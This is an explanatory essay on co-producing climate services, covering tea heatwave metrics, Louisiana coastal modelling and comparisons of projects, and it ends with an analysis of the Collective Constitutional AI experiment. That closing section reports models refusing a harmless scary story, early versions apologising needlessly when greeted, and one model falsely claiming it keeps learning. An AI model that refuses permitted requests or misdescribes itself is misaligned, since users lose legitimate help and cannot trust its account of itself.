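The same research program worked with tea growers in Malawi and Kenya and turned one of their concerns into a metric. Malawi's tea production had fallen in 2005 and 2015, when rainfall was poor and there were several very hot days in a row. *Tailored climate projections to assess site-specific vulnerability of tea production* (Mittal, Rowell and colleagues, 2021) reports that at the first meetings, in June 2017, the researchers asked how the industry worked from day to day, what affected production besides the climate, and whether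 long-term climate information was useful at all.

They then drew up possible metrics from scientific papers, tea institutes' reports and weather records, and asked people in the industry to criticize a draft questionnaire. The revised version asked which months mattered most for the crop and which temperatures harmed it. Respondents could reply by email, which gave them time to check their own weather records.

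Tea growers in Malawi said that growth suffered after five consecutive days above 35°C, while those in Kenya put the threshold at 27°C. The researchers therefore counted the days each year that fell within hot runs of at least five days. A year in Malawi with one run of seven days and another of four would score seven, whereas a simple count of hot days would give eleven. If the researchers had applied Malawi's threshold to both countries, they would have missed heat that Kenyan growers considered damaging.

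Tea estates usually digitized only monthly averages, which cannot reveal a five-day heatwave, so their staff typed up the daily records for the project. Mittal and colleagues combined these records with 29 global climate models and a more detailed model of Africa. They projected more heatwave days at every site by the 2050s, but the size of the increase was very uncertain, ranging from little change at some sites to more than 100 extra days a year at others.

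The growers also wanted metrics for rain, but the models disagreed about whether Malawi's wet season would become wetter or drier. Mittal and colleagues showed the growers the whole range of projections, and the growers preferred this to a single figure that might mislead them. In Britain, by contrast, one Met Office scientist had complained about policymakers who wanted exactly one number to give the minister. A provider who consulted only one of these groups could easily misjudge what users in general want.

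The people who helped define the metrics were mainly estate managers, representatives of smallholders' associations and tea scientists. Smallholders grow about 60% of Kenya's tea, but all the Kenyan weather records came from five estates. Tea was also unusually well suited to the researchers' long-range projections, because a bush can remain productive for a century. *Identifying climate services needs for national planning*, a study of Malawi, found that government decisions there drew only on seasonal forecasts and forecasts for the next five to ten days. These officials would have had less use for a projection of the 2050s, however carefully they had helped to define it.

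Even a well-made metric may go unused. Vincent, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *Re-balancing climate services to inform climate-resilient planning*, discuss the tea project alongside one on the Rufiji river in Tanzania, where the government planned a large hydropower dam. People in the basin helped researchers identify how the dam and irrigation might harm fisheries and tourism downstream. The researchers built a model that could test different ways of managing the river as the climate changed. But the dam had strong political backing, and the government cited studies from decades earlier to justify going ahead. It never formally used the new work in that decision, although the model could still help people decide how to run the dam. The researchers had responded to what people told them, but that input was lost later, in a decision the researchers did not control.

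### Money and modeling in Louisiana

In Louisiana, the producers had well-resourced users whose interests conflicted with other people's. The state has lost about 2,000 square miles of coastal marsh, partly because levees stop the Mississippi from depositing mud there. Its Coastal Master Plan sets out which restoration and flood protection projects to fund over 30 years, and planners use a computer model of the coast to help choose them. In *Programming Adaptation*, Nost (2018) studied how money and institutions shape such modeling by reading planning documents, interviewing people involved and observing them at work.

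In 2011 the Mississippi broke through its bank below New Orleans and began carrying mud into the marshes. Conservationists were delighted with the new channel, which people named Mardi Gras Pass. The state was planning to spend billions of dollars on engineered channels to do much the same thing, and one conservationist estimated that this one might save it hundreds of millions. The oil and gas industry wanted the gap sealed because it threatened some wells. State officials were also unenthusiastic, citing models in which losing too much sediment there made their other river projects less worthwhile.

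That concern was reasonable, since a river carries a limited amount of mud, but Nost objects to the planners' choice of question. They used modeling to find out whether the new channel would harm oil and gas infrastructure and undermine existing plans. They could also have used it to find out how those plans might change to take advantage of the channel. Even an accurate answer to the first question would have left out what the conservationists wanted to know.

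In a 2019 article that Webber summarizes, Nost argues that co-production with powerful users such as the oil and gas industry put those users' interests ahead of wetland restoration. The modeling also focused more on finding the best set of projects than on what a sustainable coast would look like. Domingue, whose doctoral research on the plan included 82 interviews and four months of fieldwork, likewise concludes that the plan benefits political and economic elites. This is closer to elite capture than the British case is, although an industry can get its way without capturing the process if officials share its priorities.

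The answer also depends on whom a project counts as its user. *Advancing the implementation of coastal restoration in Louisiana* describes a co-production framework that the state's coastal authority adopted with a research center to ensure that the research it funds meets the authority's needs. Such research could meet those needs and still not help a fisher whose catch depends on where the river water goes.

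Indifference among the staff doesn't convincingly explain any of this. *Ground zero for climate crisis*, which analyzes the accounts of 62 scientists, engineers, planners and others working on Louisiana's coast, finds that they bring morals and values into how they talk about science. People who care a great deal about the coast may still spend their days on the questions their employer pays them to answer.

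### When refusing is honest

Producers have a good reply to much of this criticism. People sometimes ask for things that nobody can predict well, and a forecaster who supplies them anyway may do harm. Lisa Goddard, director of the International Research Institute for Climate and Society, argued in a commentary in *Science* that climate information is sometimes too uncertain to justify using it, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet. In a working paper on the UK projections, Porter and Dessai (2016) write that scientists who go too far to meet users' needs may go beyond what the science supports and antagonize their peers, while those who do too little may leave people to make poor decisions without help.

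A producer who declines to provide information because "the science isn't good enough" may be right or may be making an excuse, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. A useful test is whether the producer can show that the information would not improve on what the person asking for it already does. That depends on the person as well as the forecast.

Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to sow after the first rains. In half of all years, these rains are a false start, followed by a dry spell. If she sows and the start is false, she loses $20 of seed. If she waits and the start is real, she loses $10 of harvest. Without a forecast, she does better to wait, because always waiting costs her an average of $5 a year and always sowing costs her $10.

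Now suppose a forecaster can tell real starts from false ones 60% of the time. When the forecast is for a real start, sowing costs her $8 on average (a 40% chance of losing $20) and waiting costs $6. She should still wait, so the forecast is worth nothing to her. If she trusted it and sowed whenever it predicted a real start, her average loss would rise from $5 to $6, so the forecaster would be right to refuse. The forecast helps her only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

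Her neighbor has cheaper seed and would lose only $10 to a false start. The same 60% forecast would cut his average loss from $5 to $4, so withholding it would be a mistake. A forecaster who has never asked what errors cost people cannot know which case applies. Parker and Lusk (2019), in *Incorporating User Values into Climate Services*, recommend that providers ask users which errors would hurt them most and prioritize avoiding those. For the farmer with expensive seed, that would mean announcing a real start only when the evidence was strong.

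The test distinguishes fairly well between the British requests. Plain storylines would have used the same science as the probability curves, so unreliability was no reason to leave them out. The case against single values was stronger, because one number doesn't show how far the projections might be wrong, but the Met Office could have suggested which value suited which purpose. The scientists left out wind because they judged the data not "robust enough". To justify that, they would have had to show that building engineers would do no better with the projections than with past wind records.

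It also helps to check whether a producer holds its own preferred products to the same standard. The Met Office supplied detailed local projections, though confidence was lowest at that scale. Users had asked for local detail, and the scientists wanted to provide it. The wind projections may have been much worse, but whoever excluded them should be able to say by how much.

Some producers refuse requests because they lack money or staff time. A small team cannot serve every kind of user, and it can honestly say so. But if the team presents a staff shortage as a matter of scientific rigor, nobody thinks of hiring more people. The same distinction between limited resources and principled objections matters for the public requests about model behavior that OpenAI declined.

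A justified refusal can also become outdated. Forecasters largely could not predict the timing of the rains when Roncoli reviewed the field in 2006, but by 2022 farmers in Telangana were receiving forecasts of the monsoon's start. Forecasters may still be unable to predict the end of the season, and a method that works for India's monsoon may fail in Tanzania. But an agency that turned down the Tanzanian advisers in 2015 would now need to repeat the test before refusing them again.

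## Comparisons across many co-production projects

A close study of one project can show that a skilled facilitator drew quiet people out, but not whether projects with skilled facilitators generally do better. Learning that requires comparing many projects, which several teams have done, some for climate services and some for environmental work more broadly. These comparisons cover far more places than the field studies, but much of their information comes from the people who ran the projects.

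### Six modes of co-production

*Six modes of co-production for sustainability* (Chambers, Wyborn and colleagues, 2021) compared 32 projects on six continents that tried to change how people manage ecosystems. Climate was the main subject of only a few, such as one that helped South Pacific communities use climate models. The shortest projects lasted 18 months and the longest had been running for more than 20 years. The median budget was $500,000.

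Eight of the cases came from workshops on co-production and 24 from searches of Google Scholar. The team chose projects that varied in location, method and the role of researchers. For each project, Chambers read an average of six documents and filled in a long questionnaire with someone who knew the project well. In 29 of the 32 cases, that person was a senior leader of the project. Chambers then scored every project on 44 features of its design, conduct and setting, and on how far it had pursued and achieved 14 kinds of outcome. Chambers left the score for an outcome blank if the evidence was too poor.

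The six modes come from a cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups cases with similar scores. The scores that mattered here covered four choices:

- whether a project solved a problem defined at the start or rethought the problem
- whether it worked on individuals' behavior or on the wider system
- whether it strengthened marginalized people or influenced powerful ones
- whether it relied on producing knowledge or on people working together

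| Mode | What people did | What it tended to achieve | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researching solutions | Scientists and officials studied a practical problem | Evidence for plans officials already favored | Rarely changed officials' priorities |
| Empowering voices | Scientists and communities gathered evidence on local needs | Solutions that made sense locally | Senior decision-makers could ignore them |
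| Brokering power | Third parties brought powerful groups together | New, lasting institutions | Could reinforce existing power |
| Reframing power | Researchers challenged policies that neglected social concerns | Some change in dominant views | Seldom changed policy without strong existing networks |
| Navigating differences | Facilitators worked with people in conflict | New rules and practices | Unsupportive senior figures could block it |
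| Reframing agency | Mostly like-minded people questioned their own assumptions | The largest changes in participants' views | Few documented changes in policy or practice |

The groups are less certain than the table makes them look. "Brokering power" contains only two projects, one with the heads of global seafood companies and one that restored a polluted river across the Israeli–Palestinian border. A different sample of 32 projects might well have produced five or seven modes. Chambers and colleagues offer the modes to help people think about a project's design, and say their sample cannot show how common each mode is or whether a mode causes its typical results.

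### Solving a problem or shifting power

A project that defines the problem early can start on a solution sooner, but its participants have less chance to say that the problem is something else. Imagine a valley where herds are dying in dry years. If the organizers define the problem as a lack of forecasts, they may have a forecast ready within a year, but herders who blame the estate upstream for taking the river water will have nowhere to say so. If the organizers let the herders raise that complaint, the estate's owner may leave the project, and the herders may end up with neither water nor a forecast.

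Chambers and colleagues found that decision-makers in their cases were more receptive to knowledge that helped their plans than to knowledge that opposed them. Partnerships between researchers and policymakers took up new topics over time but rarely questioned their assumption that missing knowledge was the main obstacle. In Mali, acting on that assumption would have meant sending better bulletins to farmers without oxen. Projects that concentrated on rethinking the problem often struggled to keep people who wanted practical results.

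The projects that did most to change participants' views and make them feel empowered showed no shifts in policy or practice. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of these projects were short, had finished recently and had not set out to change policy.

The largest changes in institutions and management came from brokering power and navigating differences, the two modes that let participants both question the problem and act on it. Only navigating differences did much to reduce hierarchy among participants, and projects in that mode lasted eight years on average. So it seems possible for one project to produce solutions and share power, though perhaps not in the time an ordinary grant covers.

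Chambers and colleagues also report that projects that produced more scientific knowledge tended to score lower on most other outcomes, although none of these links was statistically significant by itself. They suggest this trade-off arises because researchers spend a project's money and time on filling gaps in knowledge, which leaves less for building institutions or changing minds. That fits what the Met Office scientists said about their targets and promotions.

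However, the way the team found its cases could produce the same pattern. Suppose scientific output and practical change are unrelated across 100 projects, so that 25 achieve both, 25 only scientific output, 25 only practical change, and 25 neither. If nobody writes about the last group, a literature search would find only the other 75. Among those, half of the projects with strong scientific output achieve practical change, compared with all of the projects without it. Scientific output would then appear to hinder practical change, even though the two are unrelated in the full set.

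### How projects choose their users

Most projects work with people they already know. The best evidence comes from ERA4CS, a European research program that funded 26 climate service projects from 2017 to 2021. In the spring of 2020, a program working group sent all 26 a questionnaire, and 16 replied. *Co-production of climate services*, a 2021 guide by Máñez Costa, Oen and colleagues that shares its title with the 2025 perspective article, reports the results. Most of the 16 projects drew their users from existing contacts. About half used some method of identifying users, such as a survey or a map of interested groups, and one searched the literature partly to learn who was most vulnerable.

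In *Typologies of climate service co-creation approaches in practice*, Nyamakura, Masih and colleagues (2025) found the same habit in a later set of 33 climate service projects in Europe and Africa. They located the projects through internet searches, publications, referrals and their own contacts, then interviewed 22 people and relied on documents alone for the other 11 cases. All 21 research projects selected participants through existing networks and working relationships. Clients commissioned the other 12, usually from providers they knew or had heard good things about.

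This is understandable, because trust takes time to build and grants are short. A member of one research team told Nyamakura and colleagues that the team had weighed working in more vulnerable places against the risk of spending the entire project getting to know people. But if every team reasons this way, communities that have never worked with a university will continue to be left out. Even the projects that did involve users often limited their role. In 15 of the 33, the people meant to use the service took part only through a representative, and Nyamakura and colleagues saw clear recognition of nonscientific knowledge in just one.

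Baulenas, Bojovic and colleagues (2023), in *User Selection and Engagement for Climate Services Coproduction*, recommend a more deliberate procedure, which they call "5 + 1" steps:

1. Decide on the broad goal before choosing a product.
2. Choose the place, sector and scale.
3. List the people and organizations that might use the service or have a stake in it.
4. Assess each one's influence, power, urgency of need, legitimacy and knowledge, and check that the list covers a range of interests.
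5. Decide how deeply to involve each of them.
6. Go back over all five decisions with the people who have joined, and revise them.

The fourth and fifth steps can lead organizers to choose differently than they would by instinct. Baulenas and colleagues give the example of a city council with money and a lot of influence, and a smallholder farmer who has little influence but faces drought. They would involve the council but engage most deeply with the farmer. They also tell organizers to ask whether one participant's presence will stop others from taking part meaningfully, and whether anyone could be harmed by joining. They note that some scholars favor paying participants, who may lose income by attending meetings with salaried scientists.

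The sixth step can change what the project makes. A team might plan to offer farmers climate predictions for the next decade, but hear that the harvest depends on the few months before it. The team would then switch to seasonal forecasts.

A weakness of the procedure is that the scientists take the first five steps without the users. The people who later review the list of invitees were on it themselves. They can nominate others, but anyone whom neither they nor the scientists thought of has no way to object. Baulenas and colleagues base their recommendations on earlier research and project experience, and they don't compare projects that followed the steps with projects that did not.

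### How projects judge their own success

*Great expectations?* (Jagannathan, Arnott and colleagues, 2020) compared examples of co-produced climate adaptation research with what theorists had written about co-production. The research appeared to improve people's use of knowledge and to bring other benefits, but the projects reported a narrower range of outcomes than the theorists had hoped for.

That gap could mean that projects fail at the larger aims, or that nobody checks. The second explanation has a good deal of support, since only 13% of the projects in Chambers's sample (about four of the 32) monitored social effects such as human well-being, and 22% monitored ecological ones. Even if a project made a fishing community better off, its leaders would usually have had no figures to show it.

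The ERA4CS projects mostly used readily available measures, such as questionnaires and counts of meetings, people contacted, users' ideas that the team adopted and app installations. Some had no measures. The survey took place about a year before the projects ended, so it could not record whether anyone was still using the services afterward. Scientists and users could also disagree about whether a project had succeeded. One interviewee, who had compared views with users, recalled, "In my eyes it was successful. And in their eyes, it was not."

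Nyamakura and colleagues found no sign of joint evaluation in 9 of their 33 cases, and no sign of joint delivery in 14. They define delivery to include training people to use the service and planning who will maintain it. A project that skips these steps can carry a user's request through most of the input chain and still produce a tool that nobody maintains.

*Four Methodological Guidelines to Evaluate the Research Impact of Co-produced Climate Services*, a 2022 paper by researchers in Sweden, helps explain why evaluation is so limited. The researchers searched for articles that propose ways to evaluate co-produced research and found 25, none of them about climate services. Most recommended questionnaires with rating scales. A rating can show that a farmer enjoyed a workshop, but the Indonesian voting experiment suggests that satisfaction is weak evidence of influence. The paper recommends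 evaluating a project while staff can still change it, writing down in advance how the work is supposed to lead to change, involving participants in the evaluation, and combining several methods. To check these ideas, the researchers surveyed 61 people with experience of co-production, recruited mainly through their own networks. Almost two-thirds worked at universities or research institutes, so the support the researchers found came largely from people like themselves.

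### What a satisfied client can hide

A flood animation made for the Norwegian town of Voss shows why the client's opinion isn't enough to evaluate a climate service. After a damaging flood in 2014, the municipality invited ideas for preventing another. Hydropower companies proposed tunnels to divert floodwater and generate electricity, although the law protected the river from such works. Two of the companies paid a consultancy to make a 3D animation of a future flood, with scenarios that ended in their own proposals. The animation became a turning point in the public debate. Some residents and environmental groups condemned it as shock tactics that hid the uncertainty in the projections. One resident asked whether it accounted for the extra vegetation that might grow in a warmer, wetter climate and slow the runoff. The national water directorate, which had supplied the data, admitted that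 it did not, but defended its scenario.

The two companies might well have given top marks on a questionnaire. In *Toward a multi-faceted conception of co-production of climate services*, Bremer, Wardekker and colleagues use the case to argue that evaluators measure success too narrowly, mainly by whether users find a product useful and usable. They describe eight perspectives on co-production, each with its own criteria. Depending on the perspective, an evaluator might record what people learned, whether local institutions became more capable, whose power grew, how a service affected traditional knowledge, or whether people trusted a private product in a public debate.

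These are better questions. Bremer and colleagues rightly point out that the learning from making a product may be worthwhile even if the product is useless for a decision. But with eight sets of criteria to choose from, evaluators can nearly always find one on which a project did well. Researchers can prevent this by committing to their outcome measures before they see the data, as those in Sierra Leone did.

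In *Defining metrics for monitoring and evaluating the impact of co-production*, Visman, Vincent and colleagues (2022) propose a fuller record that tracks each step of the work, from building partnerships to the final evaluation, and includes changes among researchers and officials as well as the people at risk. It would also cover both the accuracy of the forecasts and their effect on people's lives. Among the African projects they examined, those meant to deliver a working service had better records of households' access and use, while research projects had better records of the science.

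Visman and colleagues also want evaluation to continue after the funding ends. A farmer has only one or two main rainy seasons a year, and forecasts give only probabilities. After one season, she has learned little about whether to rely on the forecasts, and an evaluator can say little about whether she benefited from them. All this requires money for a survey before the project starts, monitoring during it and a return visit afterward. The researchers tried out their framework on just four projects, which they chose because they already knew them.

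The comparisons by Chambers, the ERA4CS working group and Nyamakura include no systematic evidence from people whom the projects left out, and no matched services that scientists designed alone. They can therefore suggest which kinds of co-production go better, but they cannot show that co-production does better than designing services without it.

### Where the failures go

These comparisons probably make co-production look more successful than it is, because projects that collapse early produce few papers and their leaders have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about good practice. Ten of the 26 ERA4CS projects never replied to the questionnaire. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that their search favored work published in international journals, and only a fifth of their projects were both located in the global south and led by citizens of those countries. The bias is probably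 larger where researchers also judged their own projects.

Two other biases make co-production look worse than it is. Early evaluations miss benefits that take years to appear, such as a good working relationship that helps in the next drought. And researchers who study a single project may be drawn to one that went wrong. Nobody knows how large the biases in either direction are, so we can't assume that the truth lies halfway between the favorable guides and the critical case studies.

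Leaving out failed projects also makes it hard to identify what caused the others to succeed. If 80% of successful projects had a skilled facilitator, that would suggest facilitators help only if the share were lower among unsuccessful projects. Chambers's sample is better than most in this respect because its projects varied in how much they achieved.

### Features associated with success

Nine features were associated with better results across the full range of outcomes in that sample. The associations were strongest for five: participants designed and ran the process together, facilitators were skilled at working across social and political differences, funders and institutions were supportive, the team monitored its results, and participants came to trust each other. Projects also did better when they described the issue constructively instead of blaming people, involved people who worked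 at larger scales, lasted longer, and connected local work with national or global work.

Practitioners elsewhere reached similar conclusions. In most of Nyamakura's cases, they stressed trust and frequent meetings. The ERA4CS guide adds early contact with users, in some projects even before the funding application, and close cooperation between natural and social scientists. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of these people had learned from the same literature what a good project should look like.

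Some of the links are themselves doubtful. Unless the researchers adjusted for testing up to 44 features, about two would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Two of the nine, long duration and connections across scales, passed that threshold but not the stricter one of 0.01. Long duration may also result from success, since funders are more likely to renew a project that is going well. Trust may likewise be as much a result of success as a cause. Monitoring may look helpful partly because a team that collects data can document its achievements. A leader who believes that a project went well will probably also remember the facilitation as good.

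Skilled facilitation and joint design are the most plausible of the nine, since the field studies show how they could work. It would be reasonable for an organizer to try them, but not to promise a funder that they will succeed.

Co-production projects take a lot of time and staff. Research projects in Nyamakura's sample typically ran for three to five years with teams of nine or more, and teams from several ERA4CS projects said that three years had not been enough. Users also give their time, often unpaid, and one group told the project team that the frequent meetings were "too much".

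Commissioned services took between a few weeks and a year, with teams of two to eight. They were faster than research projects at least partly because they involved fewer kinds of user and often had a client who knew what it wanted. In one project, two meetings were enough to settle an experienced client's needs. Another client, newer to the field, asked for very detailed maps of coastal flooding, but long discussion showed that a record of how conditions changed over short intervals would serve it better.

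Máñez Costa and colleagues think scientists can reasonably do most of the work and bring users in later if the problem is simple, the risks are low and there are few users. Intensive co-production is worth more when the issue is complicated and the users are many and varied. But newcomers to climate information may need training before they can take part, and Baulenas and colleagues warn that a short project may not have time to provide it. A team that works only with experienced users will save money and finish sooner, but it will learn little about what other users need.

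## Experiments that turn public statements into model training

AI researchers can make a comparison that the studies of climate projects lacked, by training one model on rules from the public and an otherwise identical model on rules from a company. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public input into AI, did this in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment, which the researchers believe produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The experiment is an early one, and Anthropic kept the models small to save time and computing power. But the researchers published the statements, the votes and many of their own judgment calls, so we can follow opinions through most of the input chain.

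### Who took part, and the examples they saw

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company did not track race, so the researchers could not balance the sample by race.

To take part, people had to say that they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added these questions because people in the pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But far more people will have heard of ChatGPT than will have recently talked and read about it, and even requiring people to have heard of it would have excluded 42% of the country. The quotas then balanced the people who had passed the screening,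 so the sample resembled the public in age and income but not in its interest in AI.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They could not discuss a statement or explain a vote. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The first participants needed something to vote on, so the researchers wrote 21 seed statements, basing seven on ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Some were bland, such as a rule that the AI should be as helpful as possible. Others were meant to divide people, such as a rule that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the outcome, because the public's statements soon outnumbered them.

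Nine of the 21 seed statements appear in the finished constitution, some nearly word for word and others merged with similar statements. Slightly under half of all the statements scored high enough to be included, so the seeds did about as well as the rest. Still, nine of the constitution's 75 principles, about one in eight, contain a rule that the researchers wrote. Participants voted for these rules, but approving a rule is a weaker form of influence than proposing one.

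### What the moderators removed

CIP moderated the statements by criteria set in advance, which left 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements too badly phrased to understand. It rewrote statements instead of deleting them where it could. For example, "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about what the AI should not do to users. The published totals do not show how many of the 852 removed statements repeated an idea that was kept and how many contained an idea that was lost, although someone could work this out from the raw data.

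Some of the deleted statements asked for abilities that training on a list of principles could not give a 2023 chatbot. One participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity, and another wanted it to keep up with current events. Deleting these statements was honest in the same way as a forecaster's refusal to predict something unpredictable.

But the first request also raises the ethical question of whether a chatbot should inform on its users. Participants could have voted on that even though the model had no way to report anyone. The technical reason for deleting either request is also weaker now, because many models work as agents that can search the web and send messages.

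### Group-aware consensus

The researchers then had to decide which of the 275 statements to keep. Ranking them by overall support would have let a large group outvote a small one, so they used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into groups whose members vote alike. The score for a statement *s* is the product, over all the groups, of the estimated probability that a member of that group agrees with it:

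GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.723 or more. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and that two statements have equal support overall:

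| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall support | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First statement | 86% | 85% | 85.5% | 0.731 | Kept |
| Second statement | 99% | 72% | 85.5% | 0.713 | Dropped |

The second statement fails because more than a quarter of Group B does not agree with it, however strongly Group A supports it.

The researchers set the threshold by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then accepting the public's highest-scoring statements until they too contained 95 ideas. They knew training worked with a constitution of that size and were unsure what would happen with a much longer one, so they matched it. That was sensible engineering, but it meant the length of the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

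With two groups, a statement equally popular in both needs just over 85% support to pass. If Polis had found three groups, the same threshold would have required about 90%. The number of groups depends on the sorting method, so a technical choice can decide whether a popular statement passes.

Chance probably also decided whether quite a few statements were included, because the median score of 0.70 was close to the threshold and no participant voted on all 275 statements. If the votes had been spread evenly, each statement would have received about 139, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, a statement that 85% of a group supports could easily show 80% or 90% support.

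Group-aware consensus protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for Polis to classify them as a group. If a tenth of participants, spread evenly across the two groups, reject a statement because it offends their religion and everyone else agrees with it, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes comfortably.

The score also excludes statements that people disagree about. The researchers' seed statements included one that put the common good ahead of individual preferences and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and neither had enough consensus to enter the constitution.

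Huang and colleagues found that opinion on most statements was lopsided, with a median gap of 75 percentage points between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. They suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. Perhaps it could, but it is easy to agree that a chatbot should be kind, and the researchers also note that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

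A method that keeps only what nearly everyone accepts helps little with questions that divide people, such as the tobacco company's business plan. Those questions were OpenAI's main reason for consulting the public. A company that adopted this public constitution in full would still have had to decide most of its hardest cases itself.

### Rewording the statements for training

The researchers merged overlapping statements and ended up with 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution. Three people merged the statements independently and then resolved their differences.

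Merging similar statements changes how much an idea counts. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, and the researchers thought that repeating an idea could give it more weight in training. If many people independently asked for truthful answers, merging their statements removed the evidence that they cared more about truthfulness than, say, creativity. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post on the same experiment, acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. The team debated the choice and remained unsure whether it was right.

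Next, the researchers reworded the statements to suit Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, in which a grader model picks whichever of two responses better fits a principle. So "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Most of these changes look harmless, but some turned a prohibition into a matter of degree. The rule that AI should never control, rule or lead humans became an instruction to choose the response "least likely" to do so. If both responses are controlling, the grader still has to pick one, and training rewards that response.

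The grader also had no information about why anyone had proposed a rule. One public principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". The person who proposed it may have been thinking of a chatbot that threatens people, and might well have been happy to read a scary story. But when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the one trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote it.

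Principles can also conflict. One is to choose the response most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", and another is to give no advice on unlawful acts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must weigh competing interests when existing rules do not settle a case, and whose reasons guide later decisions. Huang and colleagues gave the model no guidance from the public on such trade-offs, and say that choosing them will require much more human input.

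They also describe no step in which participants read and approved the 75 principles. The researchers made the final decisions about what to accept or reject.

### How the two models differed

The researchers trained a Public model on the public constitution and a Standard model on Anthropic's. They kept the training data, settings and random seeds the same, so any difference between the models comes from the constitutions.

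The difference in scores does not necessarily come from the public's values, though. The public constitution was also longer and less repetitive, and it more often encouraged good behavior than discouraged bad behavior. If Anthropic's staff had written a constitution in the same style, it might have had some of the same effects. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not see how much the scores would vary if they reworded a constitution without changing its meaning.

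About half of the concepts in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Anthropic's had some rules with no close match in the public version, such as avoiding the appearance of medical authority.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
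| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias, nine dimensions (BBQ) | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' survey answers (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher |

The two models were equally capable, which may reassure a company worried that rules from the public would make its product worse. To measure helpfulness, people chatted with two models at once and picked the response they preferred. The small gap in helpfulness scores could easily be due to chance.

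Huang and colleagues compared the models on harm in the same way, and the Public model scored 0 and the Standard model 22. It is unclear which model this favors. Their table labels the score "harmfulness", which would make the Public model safer, but their text calls it "harmlessness", which would make it less safe, and then describes the result as a difference in helpfulness. "Harmlessness" seems more likely to be correct, because the raters were choosing the more harmless response. On the usual scale for such scores, a 22-point gap means that the higher-scoring model wins about 53 comparisons out of 100. The researchers call the difference only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. The result is not good evidence that the public's rules made the model either safer or more dangerous.

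The clearest result is that the Public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested. The test asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Anthropic describes the overall difference in bias as clear but small. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principle on accessibility may explain why bias about disability fell more than most other kinds. That is plausible, but Anthropic reports that bias about physical appearance also fell especially far, and none of the 75 principles mentions appearance. Training a third model without the accessibility principle would have tested the explanation.

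Researchers trained the Public model on principles collected from Americans, but its survey answers resembled Americans' opinions slightly less, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion, probably due to its principles on impartiality. Survey respondents usually answer, so a refusal makes a model look less like them.

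If that is right, the lower score may mean that the training worked. A person can have firm views on gun control and still want a chatbot to keep quiet about it. The researchers could have checked this by comparing the two models only on questions that both answered. In any case, similarity to public opinion is a poor measure of whether a model behaves as the public wants.

### Measuring whether a model follows its principles

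Huang and colleagues wanted a model that behaved consistently with the public's preferences, but they had no direct way to measure this. None of the tests in the table checks whether the Public model followed the public constitution. To look for signs that it did, two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts they thought would bring out differences.

The researchers designed prompts to produce differences between the Public and Standard models, and they found some. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view. The Public model's answer fits the public's emphasis on facts. Because the prompts were designed to produce differences, the examples show that the models could behave differently, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

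They also asked each model whether it agreed with a principle found only in the public constitution, which was against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. The Public model's answer was that it agreed, and the Standard model's answer was that it did not have principles in that sense. This is weak evidence of public influence because a model can endorse a rule in one answer and break it in another, and because the principle came from one of the 21 seeds, so a researcher had written it.

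Another example shows that a model can follow a principle unhelpfully. The public constitution favors responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement", presumably because participants wanted an AI that actually improved. When the researchers asked the Public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. The Standard model answered, more accurately, that its training had fixed what it knew. The Public model's answer fits the principle on learning but conflicts with several others that call for truthfulness.

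Researchers could use a simple, direct measure: collect prompts to which each principle applies, then ask people which model's response follows the principle better, without telling them which model wrote it. The original participants would be good judges, since they know what they meant. Yet *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle.

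The researchers used the same set of training prompts for both models, which may have weakened the link between the constitution and the model. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake, because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. For example, a principle about disability would have little effect if the grader could not apply it to any of them.

The team's other decision was how much weight to give the harmlessness data. Members of the public had voted on dozens of rules, but the team alone chose this weight. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they might respond to "hey" by apologizing for their previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by reducing the weight, which mattered much more than they had expected.

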